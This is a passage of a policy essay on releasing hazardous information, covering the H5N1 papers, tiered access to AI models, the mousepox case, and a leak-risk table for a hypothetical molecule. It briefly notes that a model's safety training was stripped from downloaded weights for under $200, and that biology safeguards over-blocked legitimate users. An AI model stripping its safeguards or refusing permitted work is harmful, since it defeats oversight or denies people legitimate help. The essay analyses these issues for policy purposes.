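Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, wrote a letter accusing NIH officials of planning the meeting to produce the result it did, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He objected that the experts who discussed how easily others could repeat the experiments did the same kind of research themselves. CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012) reports that Amy Patterson of NIH denied any bias, replying that Osterholm had received the draft agenda and sent no comments, and that the board's own members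 were impartial experts. The letters do not settle who was right, but drafters can avoid such a dispute by having someone with no stake in the release choose the experts.

The government accepted the board's new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The board believed it had identified a specific hazard, so the papers were not strictly undetermined answers. Still, two of the six steps would have helped. If the board had recorded in December that its advice depended on how lethal the airborne virus was, someone could have asked Fouchier. Instead the public misunderstanding lasted until March, partly because he did not feel free to discuss a paper under review. The board also recommended restricted access before anyone had agreed to run it. American policy offered little else, since a 1985 directive left only export controls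 between open publication and classification, as *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains.

The government soon began reviewing risky experiments before funding them. An oracle's operators can likewise decide who may see an answer, and set up secure access, before anyone asks the question.

### Restricted access to AI models

AI developers can restrict access more easily than the government could in 2012, because they run their models on their own computers and can give different users different permissions. OpenAI restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra in this way. In February 2026, before Astra, the company had begun a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber, in which individuals could qualify by verifying their identity and companies could apply for whole teams.

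OpenAI's 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes a similar programme for biology. The company considers each applicant's biosafety and security controls and intended use of the model. Approved organisations, such as those working on biodefence, get detailed answers that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The model is still meant to refuse to help them with weapons, and it refuses other users more often.

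Such screening can be too strict or too lax. Anthropic's biology safeguards probably blocked many legitimate users before the company loosened them. But a programme that accepted any applicant from a recognised institute might have approved the chikungunya researchers whose accounts Anthropic closed. To judge a restricted programme, outsiders would need to know how many people applied, how many the developer rejected, and how many it later expelled for misuse.

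In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose that regulators, instead of developers, decide who may use which AI systems. Anyone could use simple systems for learning, even anonymously. Researchers and businesses would have to identify themselves to use more capable systems, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable, with full records of what they did. The proposal includes a default-withhold rule for access. Until a developer demonstrated a system's safety, users would get only the narrowest access its tier allowed, or the system would move up a tier.

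Toh and Jain also explain why these controls depend on hosting. A company that hosts a model can monitor its users, cut them off or update its safeguards. Once somebody downloads the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the company can do none of this with that copy. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a model's safety training for less than $200.

Like downloaded model weights, and unlike access to a hosted model, an oracle's answer can't be withdrawn once someone has it. Wherever possible, people should therefore receive the benefit of a held answer as a service, rather than the answer itself. For example, a hospital could treat patients with finished doses from one guarded laboratory.

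### When partial release fails

Lewis and colleagues argue that if someone needs several pieces of information to do harm, the piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous. Reviewers can withhold that piece and release the rest. For the molecule, they might publish its effects on patients but not how to make it.

Partial release fails when the useful part is also the hazardous part. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations reported that a genetic change to the mousepox virus let it kill vaccinated mice. The smallpox virus is related, so both health officials and potential attackers could learn from the paper that a similar change might defeat the smallpox vaccine. Removing the dangerous information would have removed the warning too. According to Lewis and colleagues, the Australian government thought publication was safer largely because another group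 might otherwise make the change in a contagious virus without realising the danger. Some experts think the paper helped by prompting work on smallpox drugs, while others think it should never have been published.

The energy device may be a similar case. Its new physics is the hardest part to discover and the part a weapon maker would most need. Independent engineers would also need the physics to check whether the device is safe, so a version without it would be of little use to them.

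Partial release also fails when too many people need the answer. Suppose that full use of the molecule would save an expected 24,000 lives over 12 years, and that ten hospitals could save 30 per cent of them. Each hospital that holds the recipe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it each year, independently of the others. If the molecule is hazardous, a leak would kill a billion people, just as publication would. The last column shows the highest chance of hazard at which each kind of release would still be expected to save more people than it killed.

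| Who gets the recipe | Expected lives saved | Chance of a leak in 12 years | Acceptable chance of hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hospitals | 7,200 | 11% | 1 in 16,000 |
| 200 hospitals | 24,000 | 91% | 1 in 38,000 |
| Everyone | 24,000 | Already public | 1 in 42,000 |

If access were limited to ten hospitals, reviewers could accept a chance of hazard more than two and a half times as high as they could for publication. Limiting access to 200 hospitals adds almost no protection. The bird flu details posed the same difficulty, because the health officials who might have used them worked in many countries.

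*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends secure platforms for high-risk data, with different levels of access and records of who has looked at what. Such records discourage careless sharing and help investigators trace a leak, but they cannot make a leaked recipe secret again. Even if nobody in a small group leaks the recipe, a chemist who gets hold of one of the pills can analyse it. If that would reveal the molecule and a competent laboratory could then work out how to make it, treating even one outpatient could amount to publishing the recipe. The hospitals would have to give every dose under supervision, and reviewers should include that burden when they estimate how much of the benefit a partial release would recover.
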